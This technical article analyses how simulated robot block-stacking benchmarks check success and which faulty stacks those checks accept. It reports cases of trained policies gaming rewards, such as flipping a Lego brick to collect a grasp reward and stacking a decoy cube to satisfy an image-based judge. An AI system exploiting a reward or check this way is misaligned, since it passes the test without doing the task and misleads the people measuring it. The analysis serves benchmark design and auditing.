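# How robot stacking tasks check success, and which bad stacks the checks let through

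## How a simulator decides that a block has been stacked

Block stacking is a standard task in robot learning. A robot arm has to pick up one object from a table and set it on top of another, usually in a physics simulator, where a program can run thousands of attempts without wearing out a machine. In many projects the arm learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Nobody watches most of the attempts, so a short piece of code called the success check reads the state of the scene from the simulator and tests whether one object counts as stacked on the other.

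Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, built an early version of the task at DeepMind. Their simulated arm had six joints and three fingers, and two Lego Duplo bricks lay on the table in front of it. An attempt, or episode, lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, so the arm had 7.5 seconds. At every step the program received the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions and orientations of both bricks, and it returned a speed for each joint and finger. The rule that turns observations into movements is the policy. After each movement the simulator computed a new state and a reward *r*, and learning pushed the policy towards a larger expected value of

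*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Because the reward is given at every step, a policy receives more the longer the rewarded state lasts. If a brick reaches its place at step 50 and stays there, the policy can receive the reward a hundred times. A wrongly rewarded pose also adds reward at every step for as long as the arm can hold it.

### Rewards for training, checks for evaluation

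The simplest reward is 1 when the success check passes and 0 otherwise, which makes it a sparse reward. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), which trained an arm to stack boxes, calls this the natural description of such a task, but says the agent needs a lot of guided exploration to reach the goal even once. An arm that moves at random will almost never put one brick on another, and until it does, every attempt earns 0.

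Designers therefore often use a shaped reward, which also gives credit for partial progress such as reaching, grasping, lifting or aligning. The scheme Popov and colleagues settled on gave a reward of 0.125 per step when the fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when it was stacked. The fullest version added terms that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination.

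Evaluation can use a different rule from training. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) stacked irregular shapes and found that "stacked" was "surprisingly difficult to define". They trained their first policies on a shaped reward but counted an episode as a success only if a stack existed at the end. A fault in the shaped reward can then ruin the training, but the evaluation will probably expose it because the success rate stays low.

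Other projects use the same check for training and evaluation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes how one true-or-false test on the final state scores benchmarks, filters generated training data and supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. A wrongly accepted pile is then much harder to notice, because it raises both the training reward and the reported success rate, and someone has to look at the scene to find the error.

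### What "stacked" means

When people say one block is stacked on another, they mean the upper block rests only on the lower one, the robot has let go, and the pile stays up. No single quantity in the simulator is enough to check all three conditions.

To check that one block supports another, the code can use the simulator's contact flags, true-or-false signals that show whether two bodies are touching. But a block leaning against the side of another also touches it, so the code needs their relative positions too. To confirm that the upper block rests on the lower one alone, the code must also check what else the upper block touches. In simulation, Lee and colleagues reject a top object that touches the robot or the basket around the work area.

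A block's position does not show whether the robot has let go, because the coordinates are the same whether or not the fingers are around it. In one cube-stacking run in *Text2Reward* (2023), which uses a language model to write the reward code, the trained arm put cube A on cube B and kept hold of it. After a human observer pointed this out, the revised code added a reward for opening the grip.

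A collapsing stack can briefly have the same geometry as a stable one. Lee and colleagues say they judged success at the end of the episode because the top object sometimes passed through the right place by accident and then fell off. Requiring the block's speed to be below a limit, or the other conditions to hold for some number of steps, addresses the same problem.

### The flipped Lego brick

The best-known failure in this area comes from a test that checked only height. Popov and colleagues treated the first brick as grasped once it was 3 cm above the table, which they reasoned was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But while they were designing the reward, one version of the code measured the height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasp reward by flipping the brick over.

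*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce its title phrase, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without the intended outcome. It identifies the reference point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The post reads as though the reward increased with height, and one reader asked why the arm did not then place the brick upside down on the other one. Krakovna replied in the comments that the reward was a fixed bonus for any height above 3 cm. An upside-down stack would have been harder to make and would have brought the same reward.

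The flip passed the *grasp* component of a shaped reward, not the stacking check. The same paper tested stacking with a separate formula that compared the positions of the two bricks, and a brick lying upside down elsewhere on the table would fail that test.

Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same design work. In one, the reach and grasp rewards led the arm to grasp the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. Those rewards depended on the positions of the hand and the brick, so a grasp that lifted the brick earned the full reward even if the arm could not then place the brick. In the other, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because the grasp reward would stop before the stack reward began.

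In this last case, an arm that holds the brick up for 100 steps collects a reward of 25 at the published rates, while a brick that sits stacked for the same 100 steps earns 100. Holding the brick forever is therefore only a local optimum. The arm can still get stuck there, because lowering the brick immediately loses 0.25 a step, and an arm that has never produced a stack has never received the larger reward. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that a shaping bonus can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based" (roughly, it rewards changes in a progress score, so that undoing progress takes away what making it earned).

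The flip was the only case where the code misclassified the scene. In the other two, the code could classify the scene correctly and still train the robot toward the wrong behavior, so no stricter definition of "stacked" would have helped. The evidence for all three is slight, since the paper covers them in one sentence and a video and doesn't report how many training runs went wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions reject the flipped brick, but they would still accept a brick that the gripper is holding in exactly the right place.

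Height can work better than this history suggests if it is combined with other conditions. *Flexible and Efficient Long-Range Planning Through Curious Exploration* (2020) gave a robot *K* cubes of side *h* and required one of them to stay higher than (*K* − 1)*h* for at least two seconds without touching the arm. Suppose there are two cubes on a flat table and height is measured at the cube's centre. However a cube tilts, its centre can be at most about 0.87*h* up, half its long diagonal, while any part of it touches the table. A cube whose centre stays above *h* must therefore be resting on the other cube, since nothing else can support it. But the rule only forbids contact between the arm and the *top* cube, so the arm could still be steadying the lower one.

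### The parts of a check

Most current checks combine several measurements. For example, *ELMO* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, counts two cubes as stacked when the upper cube's centre is within 2.5 cm of the lower cube's along each horizontal axis and the vertical distance between the centres is 5.0 cm, give or take 1.2 cm. Both grippers must also be open, and all of these conditions must hold for ten consecutive frames.

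The vertical figure implies that the cubes are 5 cm wide, so the alignment tolerance, the largest error the check accepts, is half a cube's width on each axis. Close to that limit, the upper cube's centre of mass is almost over the edge of the lower cube, or almost over its corner if both offsets are large. The formula contains no contact flag or speed limit. The ten-frame requirement partly makes up for this, but a cube creeping slowly towards the edge could last that long.

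Checks differ mainly in which of the following parts they include and how tightly they set them.

| Part | What the code reads | What can pass if the part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Contact flags between pairs of bodies | A block at the right height that something else supports |
| Position | Horizontal offset and height difference between the two centres | A block that leans against the other's side |
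| Release | Gripper opening, or contact between gripper and block | A block that the fingers hold in place |
| Stillness | Speed and rotation, or how long the other conditions last | A block that is sliding off |
| Whole-tower stability | The support under every level of the pile | A tower whose small offsets add up until it falls |

A position test and a contact test are not interchangeable. Popov and colleagues used a position test in simulation and remarked that a contact sensor on the lower brick could replace it on real hardware. But a brick propped against the side of the lower one would trigger a simple contact sensor and fail the position test.

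### What a formula admits and what a policy does

A reader can think of bad stacks that a success formula would accept, but the formula alone doesn't show whether a robot ever builds them. We therefore need separate terms for bad stacks that a formula would accept and those that a robot has actually built.

An *admitted placement* is a bad placement that the formula would accept, whether or not any trained policy has produced it. The stack test of Popov and colleagues allows one. It measures the displacement *d* between the upper brick's centre and the point where that centre should be, and passes when |*d*| is below a set limit on each of three axes. The axes turn with the lower brick, which is sensible because the arm may nudge that brick. But if the whole pile topples and the bricks end up on their sides, still face to face, the upper brick's position relative to the lower one is unchanged,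 so the formula still returns "stacked". This follows from the formula alone, and the paper reports no policy that did it.

An *observed exploit* is a bad placement or behaviour that a trained policy was reported to use and that earned reward. The flipped brick is one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more recent case, with proper measurements, in *CriticHack*. They trained a policy to put a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby and a reward from a model that judges camera images. In one of three arrangements of the cubes, the policy stacked the decoy in 20% of attempts before training and 69% after.

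Wan and colleagues argue that training drives a policy towards states the test wrongly accepts, because the score is highest there. This is plausible, and the flipped brick is consistent with it. The evidence is weaker for robot policies trained against a true-or-false test on the final state, because the demonstration Wan and colleagues could cite in September 2026 came from language models.

Many of the bad placements that a check would accept are physically impossible. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, had a language model read the success checks of three robot benchmarks and propose scenes that the code would misjudge. The checks returned the predicted verdict for 183 proposals, but inspecting the rendered scenes ruled out about two-thirds of them. On the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, 37 of the 91 cases existed only because the test program had teleported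 an object into position. Across the three benchmarks, 61 real defects remained, 40 of them wrong acceptances. Re-scoring released policies with repaired checks changed between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's verdicts on RoboTwin 2.0, so policies do sometimes reach states that the checks misjudge. The audit did not test whether training against a faulty check makes policies reach such states more often.

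The other 21 defects were *false negatives*, or wrong rejections. In a stacking task, this means that the check rejects a sound stack. In the audit's simplest example, a cup stands on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the check keeps returning failure because the last gripper command was 0.7 and the code treats the gripper as open only above 0.8.

*HexaShell* (2026) describes a tower that the check may have wrongly rejected. A coding agent in control of two arms had stacked all eight pieces and returned both arms to their starting poses by step 635 of 1,050, but the episode did not register a success. The agent then took the top of the tower apart to try something else, and finished with 10 points out of 100. The instructions required every layer to be centred, so the rejection may have been correct for reasons that are hard to see from the finished pile.

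## Contact flags: robosuite's Stack task and similar checks

A physics engine simulates a scene in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step, it compares the shapes of nearby bodies and lists contact points where two of them touch or slightly overlap. Each entry typically includes a location, a depth of overlap and a *contact normal*, the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces. The engine then calculates the forces that stop the bodies from sinking into each other.

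A contact flag reduces this list to a single yes or no. For two cubes, it is true if any entry joins one cube to the other. The flag is therefore the same whether a cube lies flat on another or its corner grazes the other's side. The list does record the difference, since the contact normal is vertical in the first case and roughly horizontal in the second.

The flag also doesn't measure how hard the cubes press together. A 4 cm cube with the density of water weighs about 0.63 newtons (N), so if it rests on another cube, the upward forces from the lower cube should add up to about 0.63 N. If a finger carries most of the weight, these forces are much smaller, but the flag is still true. To detect the finger, the code has to check separately for contact between the finger and the upper cube.

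Some robot code does use the fuller information, though mostly for grasping. *RoboMorpher* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with different bodies, has a lifting task in which both fingers of a gripper must touch the object with their inner surfaces, from opposing directions, and with at least 0.5 N each. The grasp and the lift must last for 15 consecutive physics steps (0.06 seconds). A stacking check could work the same way, by requiring a near-vertical contact normal and an upward force close to the cube's weight. *RoboMorpher*'s own stacking task instead compares positions, with the same tolerances as *ELMO*, and requires the grippers to open.

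Force can also help a robot decide when to let go. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a model that takes in images and text controls an arm in a simulated stacking task. Its instructions are to lower the red cube in small steps and stop when the upward force rises by 1 to 2 N. It then opens the gripper once the force indicates that the red cube is resting on the green one. The force would also rise if the red cube caught the green one's edge, so position still matters, and the instructions have the arm align the cubes' edges before lowering.

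### robosuite's Stack reward

robosuite is a simulation framework and benchmark for robot learning that runs on the physics engine MuJoCo. In its Stack task, one arm has to put a red cube on a green cube. The sparse reward is 2.0 when the red cube is stacked and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward has five terms.

| Term | Value | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0 to 0.25 | Bringing the hand to the red cube |
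| Grasping | 0 or 0.25 | Grasping the red cube |
| Lifting | 0 or 1 | Lifting the red cube |
| Aligning | 0 to 0.5 | Bringing one cube over the other |
| Stacking | 0 or 2 | Having the red cube stacked on the green one |

The code returns the largest of three values: reaching plus grasping (at most 0.5), lifting plus aligning (at most 1.5), and stacking (2). It then scales the result so that the maximum equals a constant the user chooses, which leaves the ratios between the values unchanged.

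Because the reward is the maximum of its terms, the arm loses no reward by moving away from a finished stack. The grasping and reaching terms drop to zero, but the stacking term was already larger than both.

Before the stack exists, though, holding the cube in the air above its destination is worth up to three-quarters of the full reward. In the scheme that Popov and colleagues settled on, holding the brick was worth only a quarter. Suppose a robosuite arm collects 1.5 per step by hovering, and that a cube it drops stays on the table for the rest of the episode, with the hand beside it earning 0.25. If *p* is the chance that letting go produces a stack, then letting go is better only when

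2*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) > 1.5

which means *p* must be above about 71%. An arm that can pick the cube up and try again needs less than that, since a failure costs it only some time. Still, a half-trained policy that drops the cube on most attempts has a good reason to keep holding it.

### What a height margin rules out

The documentation doesn't define "stacked" any further. By the usual account of the source file, stack.py, the red cube counts as stacked when it is touching the green cube, the gripper isn't grasping it, and its centre is more than 4 cm above the table. The documentation doesn't give the 4 cm figure, so anyone relying on the numbers below may want to check it in their own copy of the code. The red cube is 4 cm wide and the green one 5 cm.

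When the red cube lies flat on the table, its centre is 2 cm up. If it tilts but still touches the table, its centre can be at most about 3.46 cm up, which is half the cube's long diagonal. A 4 cm margin therefore excludes every position in which the red cube touches the table, including leaning against the green cube with an edge on the table. Only the green cube and the arm could then hold it up. If the arm is out of the way and nothing is moving, the red cube must be on top of the green one, because it can't hang from a vertical side.

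The rule works better than its lack of a horizontal offset check suggests. The placements it wrongly accepts involve movement, help from the arm, or stacks that only just balance.

The centre of a correctly stacked red cube is 7 cm above the table (5 cm for the green cube plus 2 cm for half the red cube's width), which is 3 cm above the margin. If an upright red cube's centre is anywhere within that 3 cm range, its bottom face is lower than the green cube's top, so it can touch the green cube's side.

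A red cube that slips off the green cube can pass through the band as it falls, brushing the green cube's side. It takes about 0.08 seconds to fall 3 cm, so at robosuite's default of 20 control steps per second, the check would run once or twice in that time. The fall earns at most 4 units of reward, so a policy trained on total reward over a long episode gains little from it. But a program that stopped at the first success would count the attempt as a stack.

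A more worrying case is a red cube that one finger pins against the green cube's side. If a grasp only counts when both fingers touch the cube, this doesn't count as one. With a friction coefficient of 1 at every contact and cubes as dense as water, the finger has to push with a little over 0.3 N, half the red cube's weight, and the green cube is heavy enough not to slide or tip over. The arm could hold this pose for hundreds of steps and collect the full reward of 2 at each step.

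A policy might also come close to this pose anyway. An arm that has lifted the red cube and pressed it against the green one would only need to open the gripper slightly, so that one finger loses contact while the other keeps pushing. The reward would rise from at most 1.5 to 2 without the risk of dropping the cube from above. This argument is based only on the reward formula, and it is hard to guess whether a policy would find this pose before it learned to stack properly.

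The rule also accepts a cube that is barely balanced. The red cube stays up as long as its centre of mass is over the green cube's top face, which extends 2.5 cm from the middle in each direction. If the red cube were offset by 2.4 cm along both axes, it would rest on a 2.1 cm square, about 28% of its underside. It would still get the same reward as a centred cube, because it touches the green cube, the arm has let go, and it is at the right height.

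Raising the margin from 4 cm to 6.5 cm would rule out most of the side contacts, and every flat stack would still pass because the top cube's centre is at 7 cm. If the lifting reward uses the same margin, the arm would have to raise the cube higher to earn it, which would happen less often early in training. Using two separate margins would avoid this. The check would still pass the overhanging cube with either change.

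### Two cubes side by side

Without the height margin, the rule would require only that the cubes touch and that the gripper isn't grasping the red one. Two cubes standing next to each other on the table meet both conditions.

A robot could easily produce this placement. In robosuite's default setup, the cubes start at random positions within a 16 cm square, so an arm moving at random would sometimes push one into the other. The cubes would then stay together, and every remaining step of the episode would give a reward of 2. A policy would probably find this long before its first real stack, and the reward would then not encourage it to lift anything, since hovering gives a smaller reward.

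The flipped Lego brick passed because the test checked its height but not what was holding it up. A test that checks contact but not height can pass two cubes that are touching while both are still on the table.

### More contact flags instead of a height

A check can also exclude side-by-side cubes without measuring any heights. RoboEval, a benchmark that includes tasks for two-armed robots, has a task called StackTwoBlocks, for which RoboEval's *Manipulation Tasks* lists four conditions:

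- the bottom block touches the table
- the top block touches the bottom block
- the top block does not touch the table
- neither gripper is holding either block.

Two blocks side by side fail the check because both touch the table. The condition on the bottom block also rules out a red cube lying on a green cube that the arm is holding in the air, which robosuite's rule would accept.

*Stack Two Cubes*, another documentation page for the task, defines success as the lower cube resting on the table and the upper cube resting on the lower one, with the added condition that the two cubes "do not touch the table simultaneously". Since the lower cube is already on the table, this condition means the upper cube must not touch the table. The definition doesn't mention the grippers, so a check based on it alone would accept a cube that a gripper is still holding in place.

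Checking that a block isn't touching the table is a weaker test than checking that it has risen a set distance. If a block hops up half a millimetre when a robot knocks it into the other block, it briefly touches its neighbour, doesn't touch the table, and isn't in a gripper, so all four of RoboEval's conditions hold. robosuite's rule would reject the hop because it requires the cube's centre to rise by 2 cm. The hop would last no more than a few hundredths of a second, so it matters mainly if the program accepts a momentary pass as success.

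A second arm also gives a robot more ways to prop up a block. A closed hand could support the top block from below while the block leans against the side of the bottom one. If the check counts a block as held only when two fingers grasp it, this placement passes.

The contact test in *Learning from Guided Play* (2021), which trained robots from demonstrations of several related tasks, rules out any touch by the gripper. The test uses the physics engine PyBullet and requires the blue block to be touching the green one while "*not* in contact with both the tray and the gripper".

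That sentence has two readings. Presumably it means that the blue block touches neither the tray nor the gripper, in which case a block at rest can only be on top of the green one. But a programmer who took it literally would write "and" instead of "or", and the check would fail only when the block touched the tray and the gripper *at the same time*. Two blocks side by side on the tray would then pass once the gripper had let go, even though the extra contact flags were meant to rule out that placement.

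The success check includes no distance, but the shaped reward in the same work would partly protect against such a slip. The reward includes the distance between the blue block and the spot above the green one, so a policy would still get more reward by moving the blue block to that spot.

### Adding positions and tilt

Luo and colleagues use a stricter rule to score their stacking policies. The cube must be within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height, and it must not tilt by more than 20 degrees. It must also touch the wooden block and be free of the gripper. All of these conditions must hold for the last three control steps of the simulation.

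With limits this tight, the position test alone rejects a cube beside the block, so the contact flag is needed in far fewer cases. It still excludes a cube in mid-air. If a gripper lets go 12 mm above the block, the cube can pass the tests for position, tilt and gripper contact before it lands. Falling that far takes about 0.05 seconds, so the three-step requirement would probably also catch most such cases.

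Robots do drop cubes from about this height. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026), a policy running on a real arm released its 4 cm cubes a median of 13 mm above their target positions. It had learned to do this while training in simulation, where the gripper opens slowly.

ManiSkill's stacking task (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*) also uses 4 cm cubes, but its success check has no flag for contact between them. Without a contact flag, a check needs a tight limit on height or speed to reject a cube that is still falling.

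The table applies four of these rules to the same bad placements. It assumes that robosuite's margin is 4 cm, that RoboEval counts only a two-finger grasp as holding, and that *Learning from Guided Play* has separate conditions forbidding contact with the tray and contact with the gripper. Every entry follows from the written rules, and none is an observed exploit.

| Placement | robosuite | RoboEval | *Learning from Guided Play* | Luo and colleagues |
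|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on the table | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Side by side, one block hopping slightly | Fails | Passes briefly | Passes briefly | Fails |
| Pinned against the other's side by one finger, centre 4.5 cm up | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| On top, but hanging almost halfway off | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A check that rules out all contact with the gripper rejects even a sound stack for as long as a finger still touches the upper cube. This only delays the reward by a few steps if the policy then moves the gripper away, but if the policy stops moving once it has opened the fingers, the check could count every successful stack as a failure.

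### Counting touching pairs

A check for more than two blocks needs a rule for which pairs should be touching. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) has a task in which the robot must stack blocks 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm wide in order of size. The code applies a contact check together with a fallback test to every pair of a larger and a smaller block. For *n* blocks, it reports success if *n* − 1 pairs pass.

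A tower of three blocks has two touching pairs, but so do three blocks pushed together in a row, so a count based on contact alone would accept both. A count based on which block rests on which would reject the row, but it could still accept a 4 cm block and a 2 cm block side by side on top of the 8 cm one, because that arrangement also has two correct pairs. To exclude it, the code would have to require that the blocks be centred, or that no block directly carry more than one other block.

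Other benchmarks express success as a named relation and leave the geometry to the function that evaluates it. LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks built on robosuite, states its goals in a formal language called BDDL, with relations such as "on". Whether a bowl touching the side of a plate counts as "on" depends on that function. RoboVerse, a project that brings several simulators together, rewrote LIBERO's checker for 130 base tasks and replayed recorded states through both versions without finding a mismatch. This is good evidence that the copy is faithful, but it doesn't show that the original verdicts were right. Any bad placement that LIBERO's version accepts will pass in the copy too.

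### What trained policies have done

Nobody appears to have reported a trained policy that earned robosuite's or RoboEval's stacking reward by placing the cubes side by side or pinning one against the side of the other. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because papers usually measure success with the same check.

The closest documented case involves a cube in the right place but still in the robot's hand. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* trained and evaluated a policy in simulation, where an episode ended as a success as soon as every cube was within tolerance and on its support, even if the gripper still held the last one. The policy then had to build a tower of three cubes and a tower of two on a real arm. In 5 of 10 runs, it built both towers and released the last cube, and both were still standing at the end.

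Ten runs is a small sample, and a real arm can fail for many other reasons, so we can't attribute all of the other five to the check. But the paper treats the unreleased cube as a failure mode, and says requiring release during training would remove it. A contact flag between the cubes would not have helped, because a cube on a tower touches the one below it whether the gripper is pressing it down or has let go.

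## Relative positions and alignment tolerances

A simulator stores every object's position as three coordinates, so code can test for a stack without using the contact list. It subtracts the lower object's centre from the upper one's to get a horizontal offset and a height difference. The check passes if the offset is below a limit and the height difference is within a set range around its value in a neat stack. For two equal cubes, that value is the cube's width.

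### When a cube tips

The weight of a uniform cube acts through its centre. The lower cube can only push the upper one upwards, and only where they touch, so its push amounts to a single force somewhere within the area of contact. The upper cube stays at rest only if this force is directly in line with its weight, so its centre must be above the area of contact, which here is the support region.

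When one cube lies flat on another, the area of contact is the overlap between the upper cube's underside and the lower cube's top face. The upper cube's centre is always above its own underside, so it is above the overlap exactly when it is above the lower cube's top face. If *x* and *y* are the offsets along the lower cube's edges and *w* is the lower cube's width, the upper cube rests unaided when

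|*x*| ≤ *w*/2 and |*y*| ≤ *w*/2

Whether the upper cube tips doesn't depend on its size or the direction it faces. Once its centre is past an edge of the lower cube, it starts to turn about that edge. Friction can't turn it back because it acts at the edge itself.

The rule does not measure how easily a resting cube would fall. A 4 cm cube whose centre is 1 mm inside the edge satisfies the rule, but tilting the table by about 3 degrees would topple the cube.

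### ManiSkill's StackCube

ManiSkill's StackCube task uses two 4 cm cubes. The code accepts a horizontal offset of up to

√(2² + 2²) + 0.5 ≈ 3.33 cm

and a height difference between 3.5 and 4.5 cm. The red cube must also be still and out of the robot's grasp.

The square root is half the diagonal of a cube's face. A circle with that radius just encloses the lower cube's top face, so the offset limit never rejects a cube that would rest unaided, but it accepts many that would fall. With the extra 5 mm, the accepted offsets fill a disc of about 34.8 square centimetres. The top face covers only 16 square centimetres, so the upper cube would stay up at 46% of the accepted offsets. Without the extra 5 mm, the share would be 64%.

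When the red cube is offset by the maximum allowed distance, parallel to one of the green cube's edges, its centre is 1.33 cm past the edge of the green cube. These percentages compare areas, and a policy that aims for the middle will rarely place a cube in the outer part of the disc.

The description at the top of the same file is stricter than the code. It requires the red cube to be on the green one "to within half of the cube size", which would be 2 cm, and RoboVerse's *stack_cube* repeats the phrase. A check written from that description would accept only offsets at which the cube rests, but would reject about a fifth of those, near the corners of the top face. For example, a red cube offset by 1.8 cm along both edges would stay up and pass the code's check, but it would fail a check based on the description.

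Because the code doesn't test orientation, the red cube can tilt by up to about 17 degrees and still pass if its centre stays within the height band. If the cube rests on one of its bottom edges and tilts by an angle θ, its centre is 2(sin θ + cos θ) cm above the green cube's top face. This height is 2 cm when the cube lies flat and reaches the band's upper limit of 2.5 cm at about 17 degrees, when the opposite bottom edge is 1.2 cm in the air.

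Without support, a cube whose centre is past the edge falls off, and a slightly tilted cube drops flat. The position test relies on the release and stillness conditions to reject these poses, and they reject a cube that is moving or firmly grasped. But if a grasp only counts when both fingers press on the cube, one motionless finger underneath could hold up the overhanging side, and the stack would pass every condition. Nobody appears to have reported a policy that does this.

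The height band is much better at rejecting side-by-side cubes. As in robosuite's task, a 4 cm cube that touches the table has its centre at most 3.46 cm above it, and the check requires at least 5.5 cm when the green cube is flat on the table. So StackCube doesn't need a contact flag to exclude side-by-side or leaning cubes.

The loose offset limit also affects the shaped reward. While the arm carries the red cube, the reward is 4 per step plus a bonus of up to 1, which grows as the cube nears the point directly above the green one. Once the position test passes, the code replaces this sum with a reward between 6 and 7 that has no bonus for centring. Once the cube is within 3.3 cm of the centre, moving it closer therefore doesn't directly increase the reward. The policy has to learn from dropped cubes that some of these positions are bad, since it gets the full reward of 8 only if the cube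 stays up.

A loose offset limit is safer when the check waits for the objects to settle. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) stacks objects in ManiSkill by putting each one directly into a chosen pose, then runs the simulation until the scene settles. The code then checks that the upper object touches the lower one, is horizontally close to it, and is above it. It also rejects the attempt if the base has shifted or turned too far. An object with its centre past the edge has usually fallen before these checks run, and no robot hand is there to prop it up.

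### A pyramid check that accepts towers

ManiSkill also has a three-cube task, in which the robot must put a red cube next to a green one and a blue cube on top of both. The check in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid* is looser than StackCube's. Every two cubes must be within about 6.2 cm of each other horizontally, and the blue cube's height must differ from that of each other cube by more than 2 cm. This difference has no upper limit, and the code doesn't compare the heights of the red and green cubes.

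Suppose the blue cube sits squarely on the red one and the green cube stands beside the red one. The horizontal distance is 0 cm between the blue and red cubes and 4 cm from each of them to the green cube. The blue cube is 4 cm higher than both of the others. The check passes, even though the blue cube doesn't touch the green one.

A straight tower of all three cubes also passes, in any order. Both arrangements stay up on their own, so the release and stillness conditions don't rule them out. The code allows both, though there is no report of a policy that builds either one. But the task's only reward is sparse, and it is the same for a tower as for a pyramid.

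Limiting the blue cube's offset from each of the other two cubes to 3 cm would reject the first arrangement. Requiring the blue cube to be about 4 cm above both would reject the towers.

### FrankaCubeStack

NVIDIA wrote the FrankaCubeStack task for Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. Rofunc, a library for robot learning, includes a version of the code. The arm has to put a 5 cm cube on a 7 cm cube, and the check has three conditions:

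- the cubes' centres are less than 2 cm apart horizontally
- the upper cube's centre is within 2 cm of its proper height, 9.5 cm above the table
- the gripping point between the fingers is more than 4 cm from the upper cube's centre.

The offset limit is strict here. The lower cube's top face extends 3.5 cm from its centre, so every accepted offset leaves the upper cube's centre at least 1.5 cm inside the edge.

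The height band is too wide to restrict tilt. Even an upper cube balanced on a corner would pass, because its centre would be only 1.83 cm higher than if it lay flat. A level cube floating just under 2 cm above the lower one would also pass. The check requires the gripper to be more than 4 cm from the cube's centre, which is a reasonable substitute for checking that it has released the cube. Only the cube's corners are that far from its centre, so a gripper holding the cube normally is too close to pass.

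A moving cube can still pass the check, such as one that the arm has thrown or pushed across the top. The code sets no speed limit and ends the episode the first time the check passes, so the simulation stops before the cube can fall off. A cube dropped gently from 2 cm would probably settle on the large lower cube, but a fast-moving one might not.

Until the check passes, FrankaCubeStack's reward is a weighted sum of terms for bringing the hand close to the cube, lifting the cube and aligning it with the lower one. When the check passes, the stacking reward replaces the whole sum and the episode ends, so the robot receives that reward only once. robosuite also replaces the other rewards with the stacking reward, but gives it at every step while the stack lasts.

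This gives the arm an incentive to delay releasing the cube. Suppose it earns 3 per step by holding the cube above its destination, with 100 steps left. Holding on earns 300 in total, or about 190 if γ is 0.99, so the stacking reward has to be larger than that for immediate release to earn more. If it is smaller, holding on earns more even for an arm that never drops a cube. The reward weights are in a separate settings file, so changing them can create this problem even if the success check stays the same.

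### Distance to a goal position

In other checks, the designer gives each cube a target position, and the code measures how far each cube is from its target rather than from the other cube. This suits *hindsight experience replay*, a training method that stores extra copies of each attempt with the goal replaced by positions the objects reached later. The program has to recalculate the reward for each new goal, which is easy if the reward depends only on distances.

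*panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021) describes five simulated tasks that work this way. In the stacking task, the red cube's target is on the table and the green cube's target is directly above that one. By default, the reward at each step is 0 if the cubes are close enough to their targets and −1 otherwise.

The paper gives a tolerance of 5 cm for all its tasks but doesn't give the size of the cubes. The documentation page, panda-gym's *Environments*, gives neither figure. By the usual account of the source file, stack.py, the cubes are 4 cm wide and the limit for stacking is 10 cm. That limit applies to the combined distance

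√(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two cubes' distances from their targets. Since this account and the paper disagree about the limit, anyone using the task should check it in their own copy.

With 4 cm cubes and a 10 cm limit on distance from the target, the cubes can pass the check without being stacked. If the red cube is on its target and the green cube lies next to it on the table, the green cube is 4 cm too low and 4 cm to one side. That puts it about 5.7 cm from its target, well within the limit.

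The check can pass when the cubes aren't touching. If they lie on opposite sides of the target, each 6.4 cm from it horizontally, the combined distance is 9.9 cm and the check passes, although the cubes are almost 9 cm apart. The check also accepts a stack with the green cube underneath, although the red cube must be at the bottom according to the paper. If the cubes and the target all start at random positions in the same 30 cm square, two or three episodes in a hundred would pass before the arm does anything.

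A 5 cm limit is much better but still lets some side-by-side cubes pass. If the red cube's target is midway between the two centres, the red cube is 2 cm from its target and the green cube is about 4.5 cm from its own. The square root of the sum of their squares is 4.9 cm, just under the limit. The pair would pass more easily if the limit applied to each cube separately.

With a 10 cm limit, pushing both cubes towards the target would be enough to count as success, but trained policies don't seem to have used this shortcut. In the experiments by Gallouédec and colleagues, one learning algorithm reached 100% success at pushing a single cube to a target after 30,000 steps, while success at stacking was still close to 0 after 1.6 million. Either the algorithms missed the shortcut or they trained with a stricter limit.

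A later agent's results suggest the same. Hugging Face's *TQC Agent playing PandaStack-v1* lists a mean reward of −99.90, with a spread of 0.30. A 100-step episode without any success scores −100, so ten episodes would produce these figures if nine never passed the check and one passed for a single step. An agent that had learned to push the cubes together at the target would have scored far higher. The check would accept that side-by-side pair, but there seem to be no user reports of a panda-gym policy producing it.

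Limiting each cube's own distance from its target to less than one cube's width rejects every case in which the upper cube lies flat on the table, because the upper cube's target is one width above the centre of a cube lying there. The library stable_worldmodel, whose cube tasks build on the benchmark OGBench, defines a stack of two 4 cm cubes by target heights of 2 and 6 cm, so the limit would have to be below 4 cm, or about 2.5 cm to exclude leaning cubes as well. A contact condition like the one in *Stack Two Cubes*, which doesn't allow both cubes to touch the table, would reject side-by-side pairs at any tolerance.

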